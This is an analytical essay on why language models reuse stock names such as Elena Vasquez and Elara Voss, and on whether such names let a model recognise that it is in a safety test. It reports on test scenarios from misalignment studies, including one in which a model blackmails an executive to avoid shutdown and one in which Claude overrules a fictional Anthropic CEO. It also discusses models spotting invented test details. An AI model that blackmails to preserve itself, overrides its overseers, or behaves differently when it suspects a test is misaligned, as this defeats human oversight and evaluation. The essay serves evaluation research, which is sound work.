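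In the study, the name Sarah Chen appears in 0% to 13% of responses, depending on the version of Claude. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, with four of 30 responses and a confidence interval of about 5% to 30%. Across all nine versions, the name appears in 11 of 270 responses (4%), compared with 64 for Elena Vasquez. The three newest versions, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, used it once in 90 responses combined.

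A rate of 4% doesn't support the idea that Sarah Chen is the usual choice, but it is still very high for one full name. Readers would notice if 4% of the scientists in a human author's novels had the same name.

Sarah Chen's reputation could still be accurate for other models or tasks. The study's oldest version of Claude dates from May 2025, and earlier versions may have used her name more. Wagner was writing about examples in professional documents, where the characters may be managers or consultants, but the study's prompts mostly ask for scientists. Brzozowski and Chung also report Sarah Chen only for the prompts that ask for one expert. Like Marcus Chen, she may be more common as somebody's colleague. Informal impressions may also be unreliable, because people may remember a name better once they have heard it's a cliché.

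### From Elena Rodriguez to Elena Vasquez

The names change between versions, and the clearest example comes from documents generated for research. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained on invented documents to implant false facts. Claude Sonnet had written the documents in five sets on unrelated subjects: cake baking, drug approval, code comments, a Kansas vote on abortion, and Roman concrete.

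Brzozowski and colleagues tried to find out what a model had learned without looking at its training documents. They generated text by exaggerating the differences between its next-word probabilities and the original model's. Along with the false facts the model had learned, the text repeatedly included a Dr. Elena Rodriguez. In different outputs, she chaired a neurology committee at the US drug regulator, wrote code review guidelines as a chief technology officer, and studied ancient building materials.

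The name Elena Rodriguez appears in between 24.6% and 56.0% of the documents in four of the five sets, and in 0.5% of the documents about cakes. These figures are the closest available to a count of stock names in test scenarios, because a language model wrote the documents for safety research and filled them with experts and officials. They show that a stock name can appear in a large share of a published research dataset without its makers intending it.

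The gap between 0.5% and 56% also suggests that a model's average rate may be a poor guide to the rate in any one dataset. The rates may vary this much because the documents in a set share background material, so a name that appears there will spread through the whole set. That would explain a high rate within one set, but her presence in four unrelated sets suggests that Claude itself tends to choose the name.

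The name Elena Rodriguez had almost disappeared from the versions of Claude that Brzozowski and Chung tested. When prompted for one expert, Claude Opus 4 used it in five of 30 responses, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 used it in one each, and the later versions used it in none of their 180. Elena Vasquez had become the usual choice. Brzozowski and Chung describe this as a handover between generations, with Claude Opus 4 partway through the change.

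The change in names is real, but the idea that the newer name replaced the older one is partly a guess, because the evidence for the older name comes from documents and the evidence for the newer one from requests for invented scientists. Nobody gave the same prompts to both generations. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 also have the same date in their version names, so the difference between them can't be a change over time.

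Brzozowski and Chung go further and say that the names were "actively suppressed" when new models came out. The name Elena Vasquez did become less common. They call the decline monotonic, meaning it never reverses, but that is true only of the Sonnet models, where the name falls from 20 responses to two and stays at two. In the Opus models, it appears in nine, five, nine, seven and then three responses. With samples of 30, even the difference between nine and three could be luck.

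Suppression would mean that Anthropic noticed the names and trained Claude to avoid them. Brzozowski and Chung infer this from the decline, but have no direct evidence of it. New training data or a different mix of post-training could also change which names a model favours, as presumably happened when Vasquez replaced Rodriguez. Anthropic asks for varied names in Petri's seed instructions, which shows that the company has thought about names in tests, but not that it trained Claude to avoid these ones.

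A decline in one name also doesn't mean that a model has become more varied. Brzozowski and Chung found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly stopped using Elena Vasquez for a lone scientist, but the same model produced 100 Marcus Chens for Voss. When Voss asked it to name a protagonist, it produced 40 Elenas, including Elena Marchetti, Elena Voss and Elena Marsh, but only five Elena Vasquezes. Searching for a fixed list of full names would make this look like an improvement.

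Old names also remain in published text after models stop using them. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reported that the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen had appeared as researchers in the academic record.

### Whose names appear when the prompt doesn't mention race?

Names also carry information about ethnicity and gender, so the names a model generates affect which groups its stories represent. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, using five models from 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Each model wrote 1,000 very short stories for each of 100 prompts about American students, workers, friends and couples, or 500,000 stories in total. The prompts didn't mention race or gender.

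The researchers estimated the characters' race from their names by fractional counting. If 60% of the people with a certain name are White, a character with that name counts as 0.6 of a White character. They then divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the US population, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

White characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and the type of story. In the stories about work, their median ratio across the five models was 1.34. Every other group's ratio was below 1, and the lowest was 0.22, for characters with Middle Eastern or North African names.

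Half of the prompts described two people of unequal standing, such as a doctor and a patient in need of critical care. The other groups appeared more often in these stories, but mainly in the weaker position. Shieh and colleagues divided each group's share of the subordinate characters by its share of the dominant ones. In the stories about work, the ratio was 3.75 for Asian women and 0.69 for White men. But in the stories about school, the ratio for Asian women was 0.45, so they were more often the star student than the one who needed help.

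These models are long out of date, and the pattern doesn't match the names Claude later used most. Vasquez, Chen and Okafor are Spanish, Chinese and Nigerian surnames, and Claude gives them to leading scientists. Developers may have trained newer models to write more diverse characters, or the difference may come from the prompts, since Shieh and colleagues asked for Americans, while Brzozowski and Chung asked for experts without specifying a nationality. No study has given the same prompts to both generations of models.

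However, a cast with minority surnames can still lack variety. All 100 of Voss's software developers have a Chinese surname and a man's first name. If an auditor chose names in the same way, a suite of tests about programmers would include no women, and no one could tell why from the researcher's instructions.

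## Do invented company names converge in the same way?

They probably do, but nobody seems to have published a count. The reputation of NovaTech, TechNova, NexaCorp, TechCorp and Meridian as stock names is based on informal impressions.

Researchers who study repetitive machine writing have mostly looked at things other than company names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a scheme that sorts overused phrasing into character names, sensory clichés, intensifiers and formulaic constructions, with no category for company names. No study of invented companies matches the scale of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected, and stories about lighthouse keepers, like some in that collection, are unlikely to name a company.

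*How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) comes closest to counting invented company names. It found 1,499 names in models' output that were absent from the training data and classed 206 of them (14%) as corporate names, so even early models readily made up firms. But the study measured whether a name was new, and a new name can still appear in every document a model writes. It also didn't analyse how the names were built.

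### Names built from parts

Company names that people think of as machine-made usually join two parts. The first suggests science or novelty (Nova, Nexa, Neura, Quantum), and the second suggests a business (Tech, Corp, Labs, Dynamics). These parts combine into 16 names, such as NovaTech and QuantumDynamics.

Suppose a model builds each company name from two parts, picking each part at random from four equally likely options. The chance that two firms have the same name is 1/16, or about 6%. The chance that they share at least one part is 1 − (3/4 × 3/4), or about 44%. In a suite of 50 test scenarios with one firm each, about 77 of the 1,225 pairs of firms would have identical names, and about 536 would share at least one part, like NovaTech and NovaLabs.

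Lengthening the list of parts makes identical names much rarer but has less effect on shared parts. With eight of each, there are 64 possible names, and the chance of an identical pair falls to a quarter of what it was (1.6%), while the chance of sharing a part falls only by about half, to 23%. These figures assume that every part is equally likely, and names will repeat more often if a model favours some parts. They also count NovaTech and TechNova as sharing nothing, because the parts are in different positions.

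Claude builds names this way when it names wizards. Voss's 100 requests for "a travelling wizard" produced 49 different full names. Of the 100 wizards, 41 have a surname or title that begins with "Wander" (Wandermere, Wanderstaff, Wanderwind), and another 38 have one that begins with "Way" (Wayfarer, Wayfinder, Wayweaver). The chance that two wizards share a full name is only 5.4%, but the chance that they share that first part is about 31%. Voss didn't ask for companies, but if Claude names firms as it names wizards, a count of whole company names would badly understate the repetition.

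The naming consultant Placek has noticed the same habit in product names. In Lexicon Branding's *This guy named Febreze and Blackberry* (2024), he suggests looking for slightly awkward compounds, and gives "Filtered Pro" as an example of what a model might call a water filter. When Tech Brew (2024) showed him MuseGen, a name from ChatGPT, he thought it was "not a bad name" because he recognised both parts. These are one person's impressions, and he sells a naming service that competes with ChatGPT.

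*The Eleanor Chen Effect* (LovelyCeres, 2025) describes a small test that produced a company name of the expected type. LovelyCeres gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same request for a metafictional story about AI and grief ten times, and in one story a woman called Sarah Chen works at a firm called NeuraTech. This is only an anecdote, because one firm can't show repetition and a prompt about AI makes a name like NeuraTech more likely. The write-up, which LovelyCeres produced with Claude, also gives inconsistent counts of protagonists called Eleanor, with seven in the text and six in the table.

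Product names may converge too. Four of the same ten stories include a named AI system, and in two of those four it is called ARIA.

### Which organisations appear in published test scenarios?

Published descriptions of safety tests contain very few company names. The best-known scenario comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment. Anthropic uses that term for harmful acts, such as blackmail, that a model chooses in order to avoid replacement or reach a goal. In the scenario, the model being tested reads the emails of a firm called Summit Bridge and learns that the executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. Anthropic used Summit Bridge again in its example scenario when it announced Petri.

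Newer tests sometimes name real employers. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote their own scenarios and had a Petri auditor run them. One is set inside Google DeepMind, and another on the laptop of a founder who is closing his start-up. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a scenario in which Claude works for a fictional safety team at Anthropic.

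| Source | Organisation | Real or invented | Who wrote the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, blackmail scenario | Summit Bridge | Invented | Researchers |
| Anthropic, espionage scenario | A military contractor, described without a name | Invented | Researchers |
| Anthropic, Petri announcement | Summit Bridge | Invented | Researchers |
| Anthropic, six sample seeds for Petri | A wealth management firm and hospitals, none named | Invented | People |
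| Lynch and colleagues, sabotage scenario | Google DeepMind | Real | Researchers |
| Lynch and colleagues, fraud scenario | A start-up, described without a name | Invented | Researchers |
| The Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Anthropic | Real | Researchers |

Of these three company names, one is invented and two are real. Summit Bridge joins two words, as NovaTech does, but uses none of the usual parts. A model writes the scenarios in Bloom, but the main text of the announcement by Gupta and colleagues names no invented company.

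The sample is far too small to show whether invented company names converge. It is also the wrong kind of sample, because it consists mostly of scenarios that people designed and then described in public, while the names an auditor invented would be in the transcripts.

Even if a researcher designed a scenario, a model may have chosen the names while drafting the documents. The founder in the fraud scenario is called Marcus Webb, a name Claude also gave to one of Voss's 100 protagonists. The match could easily be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if a model had supplied the name.

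Researchers could use Petri's transcripts to count invented company names properly. For the tests that accompanied Petri 2.0, Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions with two auditors, producing 362 transcripts for each target. A researcher could list the employer in each transcript, exclude those specified by the seed, and compare the two auditors. Repeated runs of a single fixed scenario would be much less useful. Lynch and colleagues published all 240 transcripts of their sabotage scenario, but they had chosen the company, Google DeepMind, themselves.

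Anyone counting invented company names would have to decide when two names are the same. Anthropic's study has "Summit Bridge" in its text and "SummitBridge" in its screenshots, and a simple search would treat them as two firms. Matching company names is difficult in real records too. *Deterministic bibliometric disambiguation challenges in company names* (Belz, Graddy-Reed and colleagues, 2023) examines the problem in publications and patents. For invented firms, it would make sense to report separate figures for whole names and for their parts.

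### Copied names and separate requests

A company name can also spread because a model has seen it in an example. *SynthCTI* (2025) describes using a language model to write extra training sentences about cyberattacks. For one type of attack, 30 of the 128 generated sentences (23%) named the hacking group DarkVishnya, although only one of the original sentences mentioned it. The model copied less for another type of attack, which had six original examples. One tool's name appeared in 7% of those generated sentences, compared with 16% of the originals.

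Bloom could pick up names in this way. Gupta and colleagues gave it a blackmail transcript from the agentic misalignment study as an example for its self-preservation tests. If the transcript mentioned Summit Bridge, that name was in the input to the model writing the new scenarios. Bloom's standard instructions tell the model not to "fixate too heavily on any seed examples", which may limit the copying. Even with that instruction, if many of the new scenarios were about Summit Bridge, that wouldn't show that the model would have chosen the name unprompted.

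Repetition can also arise when a model invents companies one at a time. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for a list of companies "in diverse set of industries", each with a chief executive and a named successor. But the researchers set the length of the list to one, so each request produced a single company. The model had no earlier entries to differ from, and a Petri auditor is in much the same position.

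Other projects control company names more closely. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) gives the model a company name and asks only for the profile, and *MemoReason* (2026) requires the names of different organisations to stay distinct. These prompts don't show how varied the resulting names were.

### How firms differ from people

Most real firms of any size have a website and an entry in a public register, so if a reader searches for a company and finds nothing, it may well be invented. Finding nothing about a finance director called Sarah Chen is much weaker evidence that she is invented, because many real people barely appear online.

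A target in Petri can't really do this check, because the auditor would write the search results. The target can rely only on its memory from training. It would learn almost nothing from failing to recognise a small battery supplier, but it would be strange for it never to have heard of a global bank with 40,000 employees.

Looking up a name can also reveal that a real firm already has it. A name made of popular parts is more likely to be taken, because founders like those parts too. Meridian sounds like a stock name, and Claude gave it as a first name to 20 of Voss's 100 wizards. But Meridian Labs is a real organisation, the developer of Petri. If an auditor invents a fraud at a firm that shares a real firm's name, the published transcript appears to accuse the real one. Information the target learned about the real firm in training may also affect its responses in the test.

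To avoid real names, the people who wrote the invented documents for *RepLiQA* (2024), a set of reading-comprehension questions, checked their names with online searches and databases, and sometimes slightly altered a common name. *SynthWorlds* (2025) instead tells the model not to refer to anything real. This takes less work, but it relies on the model's knowledge of which names are taken, which is weakest for small firms.

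Choosing a real employer avoids stock company names, but the scenario may then include real people. In the Anthropic scenario that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism described, Claude chose to overrule a fictional version of Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. His name appeared in the transcripts but not in Anthropic's post about the research.

Company names also carry meaning in a way that most personal names don't. Peec AI's *Why be a donkey when you can be a dolphin?* reports that models describe firms more favourably when their names contain pleasant words, even after controlling for sector, model and founding decade. This is a correlation published by a company with a commercial interest, and firms with cheerful names may differ in other ways. Still, it is a reason not to treat a firm's name as neutral. The rules in *MemoReason* require an invented name to fit the organisation's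 stated purpose.

It is also harder to say how much repetition would be natural in company names. Trademark law gives founders a reason to avoid a rival's name, so several unrelated firms called NovaTech would look odder than several people called Sarah. But founders also follow fashions. *The latest trend in startup names?* (Griffith, 2014) described a wave of start-ups with people's first names, including Oscar, Alfred, Benny, Lulu and Clara. Newspaper names are more uniform still. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) removed the place names from the titles of American newspapers and reduced the most frequent wording to 59 templates, including "The [place] Herald".

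A suite with ten firms whose names end in "Tech" might therefore be less unusual than it looks. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared characters' first names with civil registries, but no one seems to have compared the names of invented firms with a register of companies.

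## Why do models settle on the same names?

No single cause explains the names. The best-supported explanation is that models learn them from text that other models wrote, and post-training then turns a small preference for one name into a large one. Researchers have observed parts of this process in different models, but nobody has traced one name through the whole process. This explanation also doesn't account for where the first model got the name. Almost all of the evidence concerns personal names, not company names.

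### Are the names common in the training text?

A model might use a name often because the name was common in its training text. Checking this requires access to that text, which most companies keep secret. The Allen Institute publishes the training text for OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the eleven core words from their lighthouse stories.

A small classifier first identified which passages were fiction. It was trained on 200,000 passages that a larger model had labelled as fiction or not. In a test on 400 more, it identified 98% of the fiction, but a quarter of the passages it marked as fiction were not fiction. The table shows mentions per million words.

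| Word | Novels | Pre-training fiction | Post-training fiction | OLMo's own stories | All four models' stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 | 1,221 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 | 3,005 |

Elias and Elara are rare in novels and in the web fiction used for pre-training. They are much more common in the post-training stories, where Elias appears about 20 times as often as in novels. In the stories OLMo writes, Elara appears 61 times as often as in the post-training stories, and Elias 17 times as often.

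The frequency of core words in the post-training data can't explain the names on its own, whether we count mentions or stories. Of the 78,958 stories in that data, 3,053 (about 4%) include a core word. Among stories written by the four models, the share is 88.3%.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because many of the training stories answer specific requests, such as for fan fiction about a cartoon, while Hamilton and Mimno asked for any story. Elara could be rare across all the training stories but common in those that answer an open request like "Write a story", which Hamilton and Mimno don't count separately.

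They split the stories by stage of post-training. The last stage here is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a set of prompts and is trained on scores from a program or another model.

| Stage | Stories | Stories with a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| Preference tuning | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

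(The third column adds up to 3,010, not 3,053.)

The paper's abstract points to preference data that all current models have probably used. The table only weakly supports this explanation. Core words are more concentrated in the preference data than in the supervised data, but the supervised data has nearly four times as many stories containing them, and they are most concentrated in the reinforcement-learning data.

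Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected, and Hamilton and Mimno counted names only in the accepted ones. If the rejected answers mention Elara just as often, the pairs do little to make the name more likely.

No one has shown that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI used the same pairs. If they did, it is odd that Claude hardly ever uses Elias, Mara or Elara, while each of the other three models relies heavily on a different one. To establish a cause, researchers would have to train one model with these stories and another without them. Hamilton and Mimno didn't do that, and the body of their paper leaves the cause open.

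### How a liking for familiar text becomes a power

Even if preference tuning doesn't introduce a name, it could exaggerate a lead that the name already has. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters tend to prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. They call this typicality bias, and propose a way of prompting to counteract it. Their model of a rater's score for an answer y is

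r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p(y).

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, p(y) is its probability before preference tuning, and α is the weight raters give to familiarity. The full version also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it affects all answers equally and cancels out.

Preference tuning looks for new probabilities, q, that give a high average score. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from p, and a constant β sets the size of that penalty. The best solution is known:

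q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting the rater's score for r(y) produces a factor of exp(α log p(y)/β), which is the same as p(y) raised to the power α/β. Together with the p(y) already there, this gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, so each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability raised to the power γ. When raters don't care about familiarity, α is 0 and γ is 1, so the relative probabilities of these answers stay the same. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, so the more likely answers gain probability relative to the less likely ones.

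Suppose a model is twice as likely to choose Sarah as Elena, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. The 2:1 odds become 2³:1³, or 8:1. If these are the only two names, Sarah's probability rises from 67% to 89%. Lowering the temperature to one third would have the same effect, but preference tuning builds the change into the model, so the change remains at a temperature of 1.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for typicality bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 when one pre-trained model measured predictability and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

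This is good evidence that raters lean towards predictable text, but it is only weak evidence about names. A name is a word or two in a long answer, and a rater might not notice it. Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality, for example if the predictable one is clearer. The test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into the formula wouldn't give a reliable value for γ.

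Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a reward model that predicted the ratings perfectly would reproduce the raters' preference for conventional answers.

### Can this make a rare name common?

Typicality bias alone can't explain why models often choose the name Elara. The bias raises probabilities to a power, which never changes their order. If a model is 100 times as likely to choose Sarah as Elara, a power of 3 makes it a million times as likely, so typicality bias should make Elara even rarer.

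The theory can still be right if Elara was already the most probable name before preference tuning. A name that is rare in fiction as a whole can still be the most probable one after "the young healer's name was". Supervised fine-tuning, which normally comes before preference tuning, could also have made Elara the most probable name.

A name can also overtake others if raters like it, which would raise the quality factor, exp(r_true/β). With β at 0.1, a story that scores 0.5 higher because of its heroine's name has its relative probability multiplied by e⁵, or about 148. That is enough to overturn a lead of 100:1 if α is 0. But this would be a preference for unusual names, the opposite of typicality bias.

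OLMo's figures fit the idea of a power surprisingly well. Elara is mentioned 2.0 times as often as Elias in the post-training stories and 7.4 times as often in OLMo's own stories. The ratio of Elias to Mara rises from 2.4 to 10.5. Raising the post-training ratios to a power of about 2.7 roughly gives the ratios in OLMo's stories.

However, three names are far too few to confirm a formula, and the formula describes probabilities rather than mentions per million words. Hamilton and Mimno picked these names because models overuse them, and don't report how often ordinary names appear in the training data. If Sarah or Thomas were more common than Elara in the post-training stories, the pattern wouldn't hold. A low sampling temperature alone would also widen the ratios.

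*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives a better reason to doubt that preference tuning caused most of the loss of variety in OLMo. It measures how much variety OLMo 3 loses at each stage of post-training, by sampling 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and calculating how much the answers differ in meaning.

The Think models, which reason before answering, lost 62% of the original variety during supervised fine-tuning and only another 4% during preference tuning. The Instruct models, which answer directly, lost 38% in the first stage and 23% in the second. A third group, which went through reinforcement learning instead of these two stages, kept 93%.

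Hamilton and Mimno's OLMo stories came from a 7B Thinking model, which appears to belong to the Think group. If models lose variety in names at the same stages of training as variety in meaning, this model lost most of its variety in names before preference tuning began. That assumption is very uncertain, because two stories can differ in meaning and still both have a main character named Elara. Preference tuning may also have removed little variety from the Think models because little was left.

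*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) found that variety fell at every stage in an older version, OLMo 2. The paper measured how easily a separate language model could predict a model's last answer after reading the earlier ones. If ten stories all begin with Elias in a lighthouse, the tenth is easy to predict.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce the variety of a model's output, depending on the model and the dataset. The OLMo 3 Instruct models started from the Think model, which had lost variety. Further supervised training on answers from a wider range of sources restored a median of 40% of what was lost. This suggests examining what the training answers contained.

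### Names learned from other models

Most of those answers came from other language models. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models had additional sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the post-training stories that Hamilton and Mimno found derive from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. This may be why Elara, almost absent from novels, appears 108 times per million words in those stories.

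The answers in OLMo 3's preference pairs are also synthetic. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes two ways of choosing the accepted answer. In one, a GPT model judges the answers. In the other, called delta learning, one model is much stronger than the other, and its answer is accepted. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the accepted answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones.

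Human raters' typicality bias can therefore affect these pairs only indirectly, through models that learned from human ratings. With delta learning, OLMo could pick up a name just because the larger Qwen model used it more often than the smaller one.

One hint that this happened is that OLMo uses Elara more often than the other two core names, and Elara was also the most common name for both Qwen models tested by Mozo Quesada and colleagues. QwQ-32B, one of the two teachers of the Think models, is also a Qwen model. But the tested models are newer than QwQ-32B, and models from Google and Nvidia often use Elara too, so the match could be a coincidence.

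The most direct evidence that names pass from one model to another is Elena Rodriguez. As described earlier, Brzozowski and colleagues studied models that had learned false facts from documents written by Claude. They gave each model an almost empty start, either no text at all or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It", and let it continue. At each step, they compared the fine-tuned model's probability for a token with the original model's and, at their default setting, scored the token as

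(fine-tuned probability)² / (original probability).

The method amplifies the changes made by fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of "Elena" from 1% to 4% and left another word at 4%. Elena scores 0.16 and the other word 0.04, so the method is four times as likely to choose Elena, although the fine-tuned model gives both words the same probability.

Four models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, each produced 50 texts on each of the five subjects. The table compares the shares of Claude's documents and of the recovered texts that mention Elena Rodriguez.

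| Subject | Claude's documents | Recovered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

For four subjects, the models reproduced the name Elena Rodriguez because they had read about her, even though the researchers had wanted to teach them only the false facts. The rate is lowest for Roman concrete, where the models could instead name Castelletti, an expert the researchers had included on purpose. The models also reproduced the name Dr. Michael Chen for two of the subjects.

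In the cake experiment, the name Elena Rodriguez appeared in one of every 200 documents but in about half of the texts the models wrote, so the models can't just be repeating it as often as they read it. One guess is that the original models already associated this style of document with the name, and learning the style was enough to bring it out. Another is that the documents the researchers searched differ from those the models learned from.

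The experiment shows that a model can accidentally pick up a stock name from another model's text. The method exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning and bypasses the usual chat format, so the results don't measure how often these models would use the name in normal conversation. The experiment also doesn't explain where Claude got the name, which must have come from some other source.

Stock names could also spread through the open web. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records of apparently fake papers on Zenodo, a research repository operated by CERN. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, who was listed on 77 of them. Pre-training data for later models may include such pages. But Elara appears only about once per million words even in the fiction in OLMo 3's pre-training text, so post-training seems to matter more for that name.

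### Do models avoid everything else?

Hamilton and Mimno also speculate that post-training may teach models to avoid copyrighted characters and sex, leaving a harmless story about a lighthouse keeper as one of the few kinds they can still write. When they sorted the post-training stories into ten topics, they found a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Several topics also contained crude humour or adult content. OLMo rarely writes such things when asked for a story.

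Avoidance would have to be extreme to produce the observed numbers by itself. Suppose OLMo copied its training stories in proportion but skipped the unsafe ones. Stories with a core word make up 3.9% of the total. If OLMo skipped half of the other stories, that share would rise to about 7%, and if it skipped nine tenths, to 29%. To reach 88%, it would have to skip 99.5% of the other stories, many of which are ordinary fiction that no filter would exclude.

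The idea also explains only what models leave out. It doesn't explain why they would write about a lighthouse keeper called Elias rather than a plumber called Denise, since the two stories are equally safe. Avoidance could still contribute by removing the most likely alternatives, which would leave a name like Elara with a small lead that other parts of training could increase.

### Where did Elara Voss come from?

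Elara Voss is the best-known case of a stock name without an obvious source. In a 2025 newsletter, the journalist Max Read reported that he found no person or literary character with that name before 2023. The earliest example he found was an August 2023 character sketch of a physicist and AI researcher. When he wrote, Amazon listed 62 books by an Elara Voss, including a cancer guide and a dozen word-search books.

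A model chooses the surname after the first name, so it can often produce "Elara Voss" even if no one has ever written the two words together. It therefore makes more sense to look for the origins of each part than of the full name.

Read passes on a popular theory that the parts of these names come from video games. *World of Warcraft* has an important character named Lilian Voss, and *Star Wars: The Old Republic* has an Elara Dorne. Fans have written huge numbers of wiki pages and guides about both games. People who looked inside Google's Gemma model also found that a component linked to text about *World of Warcraft* was closely connected to components for character names, science fiction and fantasy.

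That connection is suggestive, but you would expect a model to associate fantasy games with fantasy names no matter where it learned the name Elara Voss. A better test would be to switch the component off and see whether the name disappears. The theory also has to explain why models settled on Elara and Voss rather than the names of the thousands of other characters in game wikis.

A similar theory exists for Aris Thorne, the name Gemini most often gives to scientists. Brzozowski and Chung cite a 2025 analysis by Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions in public collections of science fiction. He didn't find the full name Aris Thorne there, and finding a surname in a public dataset doesn't prove that Google trained on it. This is still a more specific lead than the one for Elara Voss, because someone has counted the name in text that a model could have been trained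 on.

Others have pointed to how the names sound. Laura Wattenberg, who runs the name-analysis site Namerology, made Elara her Name of the Year for 2025. VICE's *This Is the Perfect Baby Name According to AI* describes Elara as soft and full of vowels, with roots in Greek mythology and no unwelcome associations. Many other stock names sound similar, including Elena, Elias, Lila, Mira and Mara.

Marcus, Tiber and Thorne don't sound like Elara, so sound can't be the whole explanation. Language models process written tokens, so sound could influence them only indirectly, for example if human authors tend to give gentle, mysterious characters names like Elara and a model learns the pattern from their spelling. That would make a whole group of similar names more likely, but wouldn't explain why models settled on Elara rather than Elora or Alera.

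Parents were naming girls Elara before ChatGPT existed. The Government of British Columbia's *Elara* page, part of its baby-name statistics, lists ten girls given the name in 2018, eight in 2019 and eight in 2025. In the United States, Appellation Mountain's *Names in the News* (2025) placed it just outside the top 1,000 and rising. The same fashion may influence both parents and models, but a name this rare among real people can't have become a model's first choice through popularity alone.

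### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could settle some of this without training a new model by giving raters two copies of a story that differ only in the heroine's name, Elara or Sarah, and asking which is better. If raters consistently chose the name with the higher probability under a pre-trained model, typicality bias would apply to names. If they chose Elara although Sarah had the higher probability, they would be rewarding the name itself. Running the same comparison on reward models and GPT judges would show whether they score the same name higher.

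OLMo's developers have also published the model from each stage of training. Researchers could give every version the same opening, such as "The lighthouse keeper's name was" or "The finance director's name was", and measure the probability of each name. This would show at which stage Elara becomes the most likely name. If that happens before any post-training, raising the probabilities to a power could explain the rest. If it happens during supervised fine-tuning, the most likely cause is the training answers written by other models.

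To find out why models settle on the same names, researchers would have to retrain a model and change one thing at a time. Knowing the training stage at which the names start to recur isn't enough, because each stage changes both the training method and the data.

| Change | Explanation it tests | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the names in the supervised stories with names drawn at random from a civil registry | Models learn the names from other models' text | Elara becomes much rarer after supervised fine-tuning |
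| Use the same names in the accepted and rejected answer of each preference pair | Preference tuning rewards particular names | Elara gains much less during preference tuning |
| Remove the examples that teach the model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content | Avoidance leaves only a few safe stories | Fan-fiction names return and Elara's share falls |
| Add two invented names equally often, one similar in sound to Elara and one not | Models favour names with a certain sound | The similar name becomes more common than the other |

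The causes could also reinforce each other. If supervised fine-tuning makes Elara slightly more common than other names and preference tuning widens the gap, removing either step would make the name much rarer, and each would look like the only cause. Researchers should therefore train at least four models: one with the first change in the table, one with the second, one with both and one with neither.

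## Can a model tell that a stock name is invented?

A model could sometimes tell that a stock name is invented, but a name alone is poor evidence of a test. A well-informed reader should suspect that Elara Voss is invented, while Sarah Chen could easily be real. Either name may also appear because the user asked a chatbot to write something.

Nobody seems to have tested whether models draw these conclusions. The evidence is research on unfamiliar names in general and a few remarks by tested models about other invented details, and the rest of the argument is arithmetic.

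### Invented, machine-written or a test?

A target that reads an email from Sarah Chen could conclude that she doesn't exist, that a language model wrote the email, or that the conversation is a test. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but any one can be true without the other two.

| Conversation | Is the person invented? | Did a model write the text? | Is it a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for comments on a chapter she wrote herself | Yes | No | No |
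| A manager pastes in a chatbot's draft of an email about a real colleague | No | Yes | No |
| A trainer pastes in a chatbot's case study for a course on workplace ethics | Yes | Yes | No |
| A researcher replays a real user's conversation to a new model | No | No | Yes |
| A researcher writes a blackmail scenario by hand | Yes | No | Yes |
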